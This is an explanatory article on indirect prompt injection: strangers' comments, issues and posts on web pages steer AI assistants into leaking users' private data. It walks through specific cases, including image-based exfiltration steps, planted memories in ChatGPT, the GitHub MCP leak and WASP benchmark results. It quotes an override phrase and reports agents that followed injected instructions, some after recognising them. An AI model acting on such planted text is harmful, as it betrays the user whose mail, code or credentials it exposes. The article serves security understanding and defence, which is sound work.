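# Data leaks from AI assistants through comments, posts and other text that strangers can add to web pages

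## What the attack is, and why ordinary browser protections do not stop it

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI model will read, so that the model acts on them as if its user had given them. If the model is part of an assistant that reads web pages, that content can be a comment. Suppose a woman asks her assistant, which can also open her mail, to summarise a long discussion thread in her browser. In one comment, a stranger has asked the assistant to find the newest message in the user's inbox and post its text as a reply. If the assistant does so, the stranger can return to the thread and read the message.

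The assistant in this example could be a chat window that fetches pages when the user asks about them, or part of an agentic browser such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet. An agentic browser's assistant can click, type and navigate as well as read, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. The stranger's words on the page are the injected text. Exfiltration means sending the private data to a place where the stranger can read it.

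In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he coined the term "prompt injection" and complains that many people now use it for jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to break its maker's rules. The confusion matters because the two attacks harm different people. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, so developers who think prompt injection is the same thing tend to ignore it as somebody else's problem. In the thread example, prompt injection leaks the mail of a user who has done nothing odd.

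### One run of text

Before a language model responds, the product assembles the text the model will work from, which engineers call the context: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the page. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and produces its output by predicting one token after another. A person would keep the parts separate by asking who wrote each, but Willison points out that the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the weakness to applications that mix the developer's instructions with third-party data in one natural-language context and have no dependable way to keep the two separate.

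Developers try to separate instructions from page content by wrapping the page in special markers, telling the model beforehand to treat everything between them only as content, and training it to give less weight to instructions that appear there. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey, so neither enforces the separation the way an operating system enforces a file permission. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that all such methods try to lay a distinction between instruction and data over a technology that does not make one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

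Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a search box and a carelessly written program pastes it into the command it sends to the database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never reads the entry as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the text of the page through the same input. That is why the NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

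A model does not obey every instruction that a stranger adds to a page. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injected texts from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four technical forms, which made 5,200 runs. The model followed the injected text instead of the request in fewer than 2% of runs. This rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, since most of the texts were crude and nobody had tuned them to the models in the test. Six of the runs may be more revealing. In these, the model pointed out that the page contained an injected instruction and then carried it out anyway, for instance by switching to German. Six is a small number, but these runs suggest that recognising an attack is not enough to protect a model from it.

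The NCSC advises developers to stop thinking of the problem as code injection and to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that outsiders can induce to use its authority for them, though they have no such authority themselves. In the thread example, the deputy is the assistant and its authority is access to the mailbox.

### What a leak needs

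According to Willison, an assistant's confusion can leak data only when three things are combined: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker controls, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

For the attack to work, the stranger's text has to enter the assistant's context, which happens whenever the assistant reads a page that outsiders can add to. Willison points out that the same is true of a mailbox, since anyone can send an email to it.

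The attack requires the assistant to have access to private data, which can happen in several ways. The data may already be in the assistant's context because it read another page earlier and still has the text in its history. The assistant may be able to fetch the data from a mail account or from stored memories of earlier conversations. The data may also be on the same page as the injected text. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven agentic browsers and found that all of their assistants worked with pages as the logged-in user sees them, including content the site shows only to that user.

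Last, the attacker needs a way to get the data out, and the web offers several. A web address can carry extra text after the name of the server. If an assistant opens an address on the attacker's server with the private data added at the end, the data lands in the server's log, whatever the server sends back. An image can leak data the same way, because the browser requests it from an address as soon as the answer containing it appears on the screen. So can a link, if the user clicks it. An assistant that can type may also post the data where the attacker can see it, as in the thread, where the attack enters and the data leaves through the same comment section.

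Take any one of these away and the leak fails. If the assistant had read only the opening post, which the user's colleague wrote, nobody would have asked it for her mail. If it had no access to the mailbox and nothing private in its context, the stranger could have spoiled the summary but would have found nothing to take. If it could do no more than print plain text in its own panel, without images or links, it might have fetched the message and shown it to the one person entitled to read it. (Other harm remains possible in that last case. An assistant that cannot send anything may still be able to delete something.)

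Willison lists leaks of this type in more than a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit through which the data left. They probably started there because exits are ordinary software, where a rule such as "load no images from unknown servers" holds whatever the model does. Closing the exits in agentic browsers would take away much more of their usefulness, because people use them to open addresses and fill in forms.

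Vendors also can't do much about combinations that users put together themselves. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into AI models. This one tool met all three conditions, because it could read public issues, which anybody can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can read.

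### Origins, and what the browser checks

Browsers have had to handle content from strangers for decades, and they do it well. The W3C, which sets web standards, writes in its page *Same Origin Policy* that the aim is for people to be able to visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. The main rule for achieving this is the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site's page from reading data that belongs to another site.

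To apply the rule, a browser needs an exact definition of "another site". *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of an address's scheme (`http` or `https`), host name and port number (which identifies one service on a server). Two addresses have the same origin only if all three match. Most of the rows below follow examples in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which use addresses under the host name `www.example.com`.

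| Address | Scheme | Host name | Port | Same origin as `http://www.example.com`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | http | www.example.com | 80 | Yes: the path does not count |
| `http://www.example.com:80/` | http | www.example.com | 80 | Yes: 80 is the default port for http |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | https | www.example.com | 443 | No: scheme and port differ |
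| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | http | example.com | 80 | No: host name differs |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | http | www.example.com | 8080 | No: port differs |

The comparison includes the scheme because, as Barth explains, someone who can tamper with unencrypted traffic could otherwise alter the `http` version of a page and use it to attack the encrypted one. Web developers also use the looser term "site". According to web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, subdomains and ports don't affect whether two addresses belong to the same site, so `http://example.com` and `http://www.example.com` are the same site but different origins.

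The browser makes this check by comparing origins, without working out what a script is for. Suppose a user has her bank open in one tab and a forum in another, and a script on the forum page tries to read her balance. The browser has labelled the script with the forum's origin and the balance with the bank's. Because the labels differ, it blocks the read. Wang and colleagues call the page the data comes from (here, the bank) the source page, and the page it would go to (here, the forum) the sink page.

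The policy does not restrict the user. She can copy her balance and paste it into the forum, and no browser will stop her, because she has knowingly chosen to do it. Scripts could try to move data between origins automatically and people could move it manually, but the browser had to restrict only the scripts.

An assistant fits neither description. It is software, and the user may not know what data it is moving, but it uses the browser much as she would. It reads the bank's page with her login, keeps the text in its history, then goes to the forum and types. No forum script requests the bank's data, so the browser never compares the labels. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often this happens and report frequent violations across five agentic browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt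 injection. Protection therefore depends on a model's judgement instead of a check that gives the same answer every time.

A second gap, older than AI, is that the policy restricts reading much more than sending. Barth states the general rule that a page may not read from another origin but may send information there, because a browser that blocked all requests across origins would stop people from following hyperlinks. This was tolerable as long as a hostile page could not get at another site's secrets and so had nothing worth sending. An assistant can get at those secrets, and once it has, they can be sent out through the images, links and forms that browsers have always allowed to make requests to other origins.

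Origins are also too coarse to separate the parts of a comment thread. Barth mentions universities where all students keep their web pages under one host name, so that every student's page shares the same origin, "which might not be desirable". Likewise, a discussion site's own text, the opening post and a stranger's comment all arrive from one address, so comparing origins cannot tell them apart. Even a browser that enforced the same-origin policy perfectly on its assistant would therefore leave some leaks possible. A webmail service certainly keeps a stranger's email and the user's other correspondence under one host name, and a forum may do the same with public comments and private messages. An assistant that moved data from a private message to a public comment on such a forum would stay within a single origin.

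### Why a site cannot clean the comment

The attack in ordinary web security most like this one is stored cross-site scripting. The attacker posts a comment that contains a script, the site stores it and serves it to every later visitor, and the visitor's browser runs the script as if the site had written it. In Barth's terms, the site has leaked its origin's authority to untrusted content. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, lists impersonating the user, watching what she does and stealing her data as possible results.

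To stop a script in a comment from running, a site can replace the characters that open a piece of markup, chiefly the angle brackets, with codes that a browser displays but does not interpret. The site does this before it shows the comment, and developers call it escaping or encoding. UT Austin tells its programmers to encode all untrusted output because this neutralises any code in it. The university also notes in its guidance that Django, a common toolkit for building sites, escapes such data automatically. Escaping works because browsers follow a strict grammar in which a script can begin only with certain characters.

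Suppose a comment contains a plain-English request for the newest message in the reader's inbox. It has no angle brackets, so escaping leaves the text unchanged. This is the correct behavior, since people need to be able to read one another's comments.

A site could search for suspicious wording instead. Khodayari and colleagues did something similar for research, searching the web for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They could confirm only about half of some 31,000 matches as real injections. The false alarms included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. They also expect to have missed injected text that is implicit, obfuscated or not in English. The method is workable for measurement because researchers can check the matches afterwards. A forum that deleted every matching comment would remove legitimate discussion of the attack and still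 miss injections worded as polite requests.

The two attacks also differ in where the attacker must put the hostile text. In cross-site scripting, he must get his script onto the source page, where the data is, so the bank's customers are safe if its pages are clean. With an assistant, as Wang and colleagues point out, he writes on the sink page, and the assistant brings him the data. The bank may have made no mistake, and it has nothing on its own pages to clean. The forum escaped the comment, so it also met the standards that web developers have followed up to now.

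Barth warned about this kind of problem in his document fifteen years ago. Many sites handle untrusted material by serving it in passive formats, such as images, that browsers give no authority. He writes that a new feature that gave authority to this content would risk opening holes in existing applications. An assistant that follows instructions written in plain sentences is such a feature. It makes millions of comment sections less safe to read, even though the sites themselves have not changed.

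### Where strangers can write, and what reaches the model

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One owns the page, or has taken it over, and can put anything on it. Their example is a Google Form, which anyone can create. The other is a user who can add something to a page that belongs to someone else. This attacker controls less of the page but has the great advantage that people already trust and visit it.

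Web developers call the material that users add to a site "user-generated content". It includes comments, posts, replies, reviews and listings. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text in job adverts and marketplace listings. Profile fields are easy to overlook, but a short biography can appear wherever the site shows the user who wrote it. On GitHub, strangers can file issues on public projects. Wang and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a maintainer asks his assistant to reply to an issue with "We are working on it", but the issue contains an instruction to click a link instead. Many wikis let anyone edit their pages. A person can also plant a sentence in a video's transcript by saying it aloud in the video.

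Advertisements usually sit in a frame, a window within the page that shows content from a different origin. The same-origin policy stops scripts in the page and the frame from reading each other's content. But a user who asks an assistant for a summary may want the framed parts included. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests from January and February 2026, four assistants read frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The others left out all frames, even harmless ones from the same origin.

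Browsers treat images as content without authority, but images can carry words too, either in the picture itself or in the description that a site attaches to it for blind readers. An attack through an image may even work without words. Wang and colleagues cite WebInject, an earlier attack that computes a faint pattern to lay over a page, so that a model looking at a screenshot of it is steered towards the attacker's task. This requires full knowledge of the model's internals, which most commenters don't have.

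How much of this the model receives depends on how the product hands the page over.

| Form | What the model gets | What becomes of hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | The page's source, with its tags, attributes and programmers' notes | It arrives, together with the styling that hides it |
| Extracted text | The words alone | Often arrives, looking like any other sentence |
| Accessibility tree | The outline of headings, links, buttons and labels that browsers make for screen readers | Text that the styling switches off drops out; tiny, pale or off-screen text can stay |
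| Screenshot | A picture of the page | Drops out, unless some trace of contrast remains |
| Search snippet | A few lines that a search engine took from the page | Depends on what the search engine kept |

The form in which a model receives a page affects how often it follows injected text. Khodayari and colleagues gave their models each page as plain text, as markup, as the raw server response, and as a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The models followed the injected text in 3.9 per cent of runs with plain text, 1.1 per cent with either markup or snapshots, and 0.2 per cent with raw responses. The researchers' explanation is that the richer forms include signs that a passage was meant to be invisible, which are lost in plain text.

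The low figures for markup and raw responses make the models look more robust than they are, though, because a failed run does not leak data. These inputs are long, and the model produced nothing usable in 20 per cent of runs with markup and 26 per cent with raw responses. Plain text and snapshots make a fairer comparison because errors were rare with both, and the gap between them is still more than threefold. Part of that gap may come from hidden text that was never included in the snapshot.

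Much of the writing about this attack focuses on hidden text. Willison's page *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a web guide contained a passage in letters one pixel high. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected credentials from the user's files and sent them out by opening a malicious site. Other people hide text by making it white on a white background, pushing it off the edge of the window or covering it with another element.

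Attackers hide text only to keep people from noticing it, and hiding it can make the attack fail because the assistant may not see it either. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked assistants about hidden elements, only Atlas and Claude for Chrome could see them. Every assistant in the test read ordinary text further down the page than the user had scrolled. In many cases, an attacker does not need to hide a comment, because people who ask for a summary of four hundred comments do not want to read them.

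Visible text is also the easiest kind for a commenter to add, because comment boxes usually offer only a few formatting options. Most of the injected text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web was invisible, but most of it also came from site operators, who control fonts and colours and can write in technical headers that visitors don't see. A product that strips every hidden element before the model reads the page therefore still lets plain comments through.

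### What the user has to do

Attacks of this kind differ widely in what the victim must do for them to work, which matters a good deal in judging how dangerous each one is.

The most demanding version of the attack requires the user to click a link that the attacker has prepared. The link opens the assistant with a request already filled in, so the attacker's text appears where the user's own would go. The attacker doesn't need to post a comment on any page, but does have to lure someone into clicking, as in ordinary phishing, and a cautious person may decline.

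A request for a summary is much easier to get, because users ask for summaries all day. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sketch a leak that starts with such a request. The user visits the attacker's page, which displays a page from another origin in a frame, and asks for a summary. The injected text instructs the assistant to include the frame's contents and write the result into a form, which then submits automatically. They add that sites with secrets mostly refuse to appear in other sites' frames, so the greater worry may be the reverse, where a malicious advertisement steals from the page around it. An attacker who uses his own page still has to bring the user there, whereas a comment on a busy thread reaches users who are already reading it. The Reddit comment that got Comet to access a user's email in August 2025 worked this way.

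When a user asks a question that makes the assistant search the web, the assistant chooses which results to open, and the user may never learn which ones it chose. It reads those pages, including any comments, and writes its answer. The attacker's difficulty is getting his text onto a page that the search will return for a question somebody will ask.

An assistant can also work in the background on a request the user made earlier. One that sorts the mail every morning or watches a marketplace for a certain bicycle reads strangers' text on a schedule, with nobody looking at the screen. Some products even offer help without being asked. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants of that kind in simulation. A seller who could write only in the material attached to his own offer raised the rate at which simulated users accepted it by an average of 77 percentage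 points in the most susceptible of three environments. The experiments show that injected text can take effect without a separate request from the user, but they do not demonstrate a leak, because no private data left the assistant.

A leak is a drive-by leak if it needs nothing from the user beyond an ordinary request. The summary, the question that triggers a search and the background task all qualify, but the crafted link does not. The background task qualifies because the user made an ordinary request when she set it up. The test applies to the whole attack, including how the data leaves. If the injected text reaches the assistant through a summary, but the data leaves only when the user clicks a link in the answer or approves a message the assistant has drafted, the leak is not drive-by, because she had to do something more and had one chance to notice.

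## 2023 to mid-2025: the first demonstrations against assistants that read pages

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and published the first systematic study of it, *Not what you've signed up for*, in February 2023. The first chat assistants with web search were just reaching the public then. The researchers had built their test applications before that, based on guesses about what such products might one day do.

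The main test system was a chat application running on an OpenAI model (GPT-4, in the revised version of the paper). It had tools to search the web, read the page the user had open, fetch a URL, read and send email, look people up in an address book and keep notes between conversations. Because every tool was a mock-up that returned prepared content, the tests could harm nobody, but they are evidence only about models with tools, not about finished products.

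Bing Chat was a finished Microsoft product that ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page was open from a sidebar in the Edge browser. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in a page's HTML comments, which people viewing the page don't see. They kept the page on their own computer so that no one else's assistant would read it. Bing Chat followed the instructions. In one session, the researchers used them to make it seek the user's real name without making him suspicious. They played the user, a journalist, and began by asking about the weather. Bing Chat asked what he was doing the next day, what work he did and whether he wrote under his own name. When he gave his name, Bing Chat offered him a link to an exclusive online community. The "code" at the end of the address was his name with the letters rearranged.

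This was a laborious way to leak data, since the user had to volunteer his name and then click. But the injected text stated the goal without scripting the small talk, which the model produced itself. Microsoft's filter ended a Bing Chat session if the user typed a known kind of jailbreak, but the same text took effect when it came from a page.

The paper gives no success rates. The researchers tried their prompts by hand and left measurement to later work because a long conversation can branch in too many ways to score easily. They report that the attacks often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes in the prompts, so an attacker at that time probably needed very little skill.

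In the researchers' mock-up, one email made the assistant forward it to the people in the user's address book, so that it spread like a computer worm. Another injected text got the assistant to save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, which restarted the attack. A short instruction hidden in an encyclopedia article made the assistant fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers also expected attackers to use social media posts that turn up in searches and to target assistants that both read and send email. Their forecasts have held up well. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was about to become such an assistant. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) recounts EchoLeak, a later attack on Copilot in which a single crafted email extracted company data.

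### How a chat window sends data out

The journalist had to click a link, but within weeks two people had independently found a way to remove that step. Roman Samoilenko found it at the end of March 2023, and Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, found it a few days later, according to Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins*.

The method relies on Markdown, a simple notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and pictures. Models write their answers in Markdown, and the chat window converts them into a formatted page. To include a picture, the model writes a description and the address where the picture is stored.

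1. The assistant reads a page, and the injected text enters its context with everything else.
2. The injected text asks for a picture whose address is on the attacker's server, with some private text added at the end. The attacker usually wants that text encoded, so that spaces and punctuation don't break the address.
3. The model writes the address. At this point it has only produced a line of text, which is all it can do.
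4. The chat window converts the line into a picture, and the user's browser requests it from the attacker's server.
5. The server records the address it received, private text included. It can send back a picture one pixel wide, so the user sees nothing odd.

Samoilenko used a single-pixel image, but his way of delivering the instructions was cruder. Willison (2023), in *14th April 2023*, describes how a website added the instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, which the visitor then pasted into ChatGPT. Rehberger's attack worked without any pasting. In Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, he has the sidebar read a page that contains injected text and, further down, a secret. The injected text took effect at once but told Bing Chat to wait two turns of conversation before inserting an image. The image's address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, including any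 passwords Bing Chat could find. Rehberger concludes that a comment or an advertisement is enough to steal any other data on the same page.

This was already a complete attack by comment, but the sidebar could reach only the open page and the conversation. ChatGPT's plugins, add-ons that connected the assistant to other services, widened its reach the next month. Rehberger asked ChatGPT to read a web page through a plugin called WebPilot. Text injected into the page made ChatGPT use a second plugin, Zapier, to fetch the latest message from his Gmail account, summarise it in twenty words and add the encoded summary to a web address. WebPilot then opened that address, so the attack didn't need a picture. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison calls it the first working theft of private data through plugins that he had seen.

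### What the vendors closed

Rehberger reported the Bing Chat leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix. His old attacks no longer worked. As far as he could tell from outside, the main change was a content security policy, in which a site lists the places the browser may load content from. Bing Chat's policy now allowed pictures from only four addresses, all Microsoft's own. The policy affects only the fourth step of the leak, so a comment could still steer the answer or put a misleading link in it for the user to click.

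OpenAI took until December 2023 to act on the same leak in ChatGPT, and it chose a different kind of fix. Willison (2023), in *21st December 2023*, was puzzled by it. Instead of refusing pictures from outside, the chat window now asked an OpenAI service whether each address was safe before displaying the picture. Rehberger had demonstrated the leak to an audience the day before he noticed the change, and in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* he called the fix imperfect but welcome. A list of four addresses is easy to reason about. A service that judges any address on the web has to be right about all of them, and the software on the user's device has to remember to ask. (Researchers returned to a later version of this check in November 2025.)

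Other companies made the same mistake one at a time. When GitHub fixed the flaw in Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers, in June 2024, Willison (2024) listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier cases. GitHub stopped displaying images from untrusted addresses, much as Microsoft had done a year before. Both the flaw and the fix were public by then, so developers of new chat windows seem not to have realized that displaying images could leak data.

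### A memory that outlasts the page

All these attacks ended with the conversation. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, on by default, which stored facts about the user and brought them into later conversations. Rehberger showed in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT* that an attacker could write to this memory through a file in a connected account, an uploaded image or a web page that ChatGPT opened. According to a news report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2024), *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, ChatGPT stored as facts that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the earth was flat.

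OpenAI closed his report. According to TechSpot, the company considered planted memories a safety issue rather than a security issue. This is understandable, because a false memory on its own misleads the user but doesn't send data to anyone.

In September 2024, Rehberger described a version that did send data out, in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The injected text saved an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. From then on, ChatGPT's macOS app copied everything the user typed and every answer to Rehberger's server, in that conversation and all later ones. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a web page once. The data again left through an image. OpenAI's address check had been in place for nine months, but it did not stop the leak in this app.

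This time OpenAI issued a fix, but again it only blocked the route by which data left. Futurism quotes Rehberger's warning that a website "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". *Hidden in Memory*, a study of 2026 models, shows that attackers can still plant memories, with up to 99.8 per cent of attempts succeeding on GPT-5.5. Successfully planted memories led to the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model.

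### Services that hold strangers' posts and private data together

Rehberger's attacks combined a hostile page with private data held somewhere else. Many work platforms store private data alongside text that an attacker could have written, and three disclosures between August 2024 and May 2025 concerned such platforms. The first, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, described an attack on the assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* described one on the assistant of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) dealt with assistants that users had connected to GitHub. Legit Security and Invariant Labs both sell products against such attacks.

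| | Slack AI | GitLab Duo | GitHub connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write | Any member of the workspace, in a public channel | Anyone who could comment on or propose code to a public project | Anyone on GitHub, in an issue on a public project |
| What was private | Messages in channels closed to the attacker | Code and confidential issues in private projects | The user's private projects |
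| How it left | A link | A picture | A public pull request |
| What the user did | Asked a question, then clicked the link | Asked about a file | Asked for a look at the open issues |

Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages a user is allowed to see, including those in public channels she has never joined, so an attacker could post in a channel she had no reason to open. *20th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes an example in which the user kept an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. The attacker's message got Slack AI to present a link with the key at the end of its address. The user had to click the link for the key to leak, so the leak was not drive-by.

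Slack announced a patch a day after PromptArmor published. SC Media described the flaw as a risk of insider phishing because the attacker had to belong to the same workspace. That requirement makes the Slack case less serious than an attack through a comment on the open web. PromptArmor had anticipated the point about insiders, saying that they had already leaked material from the Slack workspaces of companies such as Disney and Uber, and that this attack would let them take data from channels they could not enter.

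GitLab Duo had no such gate. Legit Security hid instructions in comments, issue descriptions, proposed changes, commit messages and the code itself, and Duo responded to all of them. One way to hide a comment was to write it as a mathematical formula in white. Duo could see whatever the user could see, including private projects, so an attacker only needed a way to get the data out. GitLab ran Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a widely used program that strips scripts out of web content but leaves pictures and links alone because they are harmless in ordinary web security. Duo also displayed its answers line by line as they arrived, and the researchers found that raw markup in an answer could take effect before the software had worked out the structure around it. They put an instruction in a file in a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, the user's browser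 requested a picture whose address contained code from a private project. Legit Security says the same method could have leaked a confidential report of an unpatched security hole, though its demonstration took only code.

The company reported the flaw to GitLab on 12 February 2025 and published its findings on 22 May, after GitLab had stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com. In *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, Willison described the case as another example of the classic image leak, a technique that was by then two years old.

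Nobody could have blocked the GitHub leak in this way. Invariant Labs set up a demonstration in which a user had a public project, a small Pacman game, and several private ones. In an issue on the game, a stranger asked for more information about the game's author. The user told Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to look at the open issues. Claude Opus 4 read the stranger's issue, collected details from the private projects and put them in a pull request on the public one, where anybody could read them. The details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

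The connection did only what people install it to do. All the data stayed on github.com, so a check that compared origins would not have flagged the leak. The protection in place was Claude Desktop's default request for confirmation before each tool call. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching, and only those users could have their data leaked without approving each call. Other users could have stopped the leak if they read each request closely enough to notice private details in an otherwise normal pull request.

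### An agent that types, and a test for such agents

An assistant that operates a browser can leak data by typing it into a web page, as well as through the images and links that can leak data from chat windows. Rehberger published *ChatGPT Operator* on Embrace the Red in February 2025, just after OpenAI released Operator, an assistant of this kind. He looked for a case in which Operator would go to a second site where the user was logged in and bring back information from it.

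Rehberger used a GitHub issue to make Operator leak the email address in a user's private profile on the forum Hacker News. The issue's title presented this as a routine programming task, combining the address with another piece of text, and the issue pointed to a page on Rehberger's own site for doing so. Operator normally asked the user before it submitted a form. Willison (2025) explains in *17th February 2025* that the text box on Rehberger's page had no submit button and sent its contents to the server as Operator typed, so Operator never asked. The data came from Hacker News (the source page) and went to Rehberger's page (the sink page), while the injected text was on a third, unrelated site. Willison worried that Operator kept users logged in between sessions unless they remembered to clear their logins.

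A demonstration like this shows that a leak can happen, but we can't infer much about how often other attempts would succeed from one success found by searching for a good case. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often attacks succeed with *WASP*, a benchmark from Meta's research laboratory. They objected that some earlier tests gave the attacker control of the whole page, since someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without an AI. They also objected that other tests counted an attack as a success if the agent printed a silly phrase, which harms nobody.

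WASP runs on private copies of GitLab and a Reddit-style forum, filled with pages from the real sites. The attacker can open issues, write posts and add comments, but cannot change the layout, create pop-ups, edit what other people wrote or see inside the agent. The benchmark includes 21 goals for the attacker, such as deleting a project, changing the user's email address or harassing another member. Five of them are leaks, in which the agent must add private information to a web address and open it. Each goal is paired with two easy requests from the user, such as leaving a comment, and with two forms of injected text, for a total of 84 cases.

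One form is a plain paragraph with an urgent tone, claiming that the user's request requires a detour. The other hides the attacker's instruction inside a link, after the `#` sign, where web servers ignore it. The agent clicks the link and then finds the instruction in the new page's address. Evtimov and colleagues designed the link version for agents that keep no record of earlier pages, but it also worked on others. It diverted an agent running on GPT-4o in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for the plain paragraph.

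They scored every run twice, using a language model to judge whether the agent had left the user's task for the attacker's, and a fixed rule to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. The last column below comes from a separate test on ordinary tasks with no attacker.

| Agent | Began the attacker's task | Finished it | Finished ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 11% |
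| GPT-4o, reading an outline of the page | 32.1% | 1.2% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots as well | 42.9% | 3.6% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a full desktop | 58.3% | 6.0% | 2% |
| o1 | 58.3% | 15.5% | 21% |

Across all set-ups, agents began the attacker's task in 16 to 86 per cent of cases and finished it in 0 to 17 per cent. Both highest figures came from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with its standing instructions placed differently. OpenAI had trained o1 and GPT-4o mini to give text from tools the lowest priority, so Evtimov and colleagues passed them the web pages as tool output to make that training apply. Each agent still strayed from the user's task in more than half the cases.

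To see where the attacks failed, the researchers labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injected text served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often it got lost and clicked on something unrelated. The attacks that succeeded had serious results. In one, an agent asked to upvote a post followed a link to the account settings, replaced the user's email address with the attacker's and saved the change.

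Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence". They thought the gap would close as agents improved, because an agent that gets better at finding the right button for its user also gets better at finding it for an attacker. A low rate of completed attacks was therefore reassuring only if something else restrained the agent.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the phrase suggests. It rests mostly on o1, which did best at ordinary tasks and also finished the most attacks. The other results don't follow this pattern. Claude completed only 2 per cent of the ordinary tasks but still finished more attacks than GPT-4o did. This may be partly because Claude had to log in by itself and move a mouse around a whole desktop, which used up many of its actions in the ordinary tasks. The experiment used three sets of tools and only a handful of models,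 so it cannot separate the effect of a model's skill from the effect of its tools. The scores also cover only models from 2024 and early 2025, and attacks that people wrote by hand with little effort.

### Product bugs or a flaw in the design

By mid-2025 hardly anyone in computer security denied the danger. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes indirect prompt injection in its first entry, as Chen and colleagues note. Companies still treated most leaks like any other bug. A researcher reported the leak, the company patched the product, and the researcher published the findings.

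Greshake and colleagues had seen in 2023 that the attack would fit this procedure badly. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but said it was a grey area whether the attack counted as a new vulnerability, because people already knew that prompts could steer a model. A model that obeys a comment is harder to report than a leak through a picture, where there is a faulty component to fix and a test that shows when it works again. OpenAI's handling of the false memories fits this pattern, since it closed the report about pages planting them and acted on the one about where the data was sent.

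The patches were reasonable for chat windows. They stopped the leaks that researchers had reported, and users lost little by seeing fewer images in their answers. But each patch blocked only one way for data to leak from one product. After GitLab fixed its assistant, Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that the rendering bug was gone but the risk remained.

Invariant Labs went furthest in rejecting the idea that the problem was a bug. It said that GitHub could not fix it by patching its own server, because the fault lay in how an agent combines tools that each work properly. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* included "no obvious fix" in its headline. Invariant Labs proposed that an agent that has opened one project should not be allowed to touch another in the same session. It had a commercial interest in this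 rule, since it sold the software to enforce it. The rule would have prevented the leak from the Pacman game however the model responded to the stranger's issue, but it would also have kept an assistant from copying a fix between a programmer's own projects.

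## August to October 2025: a Reddit comment that reached a user's email

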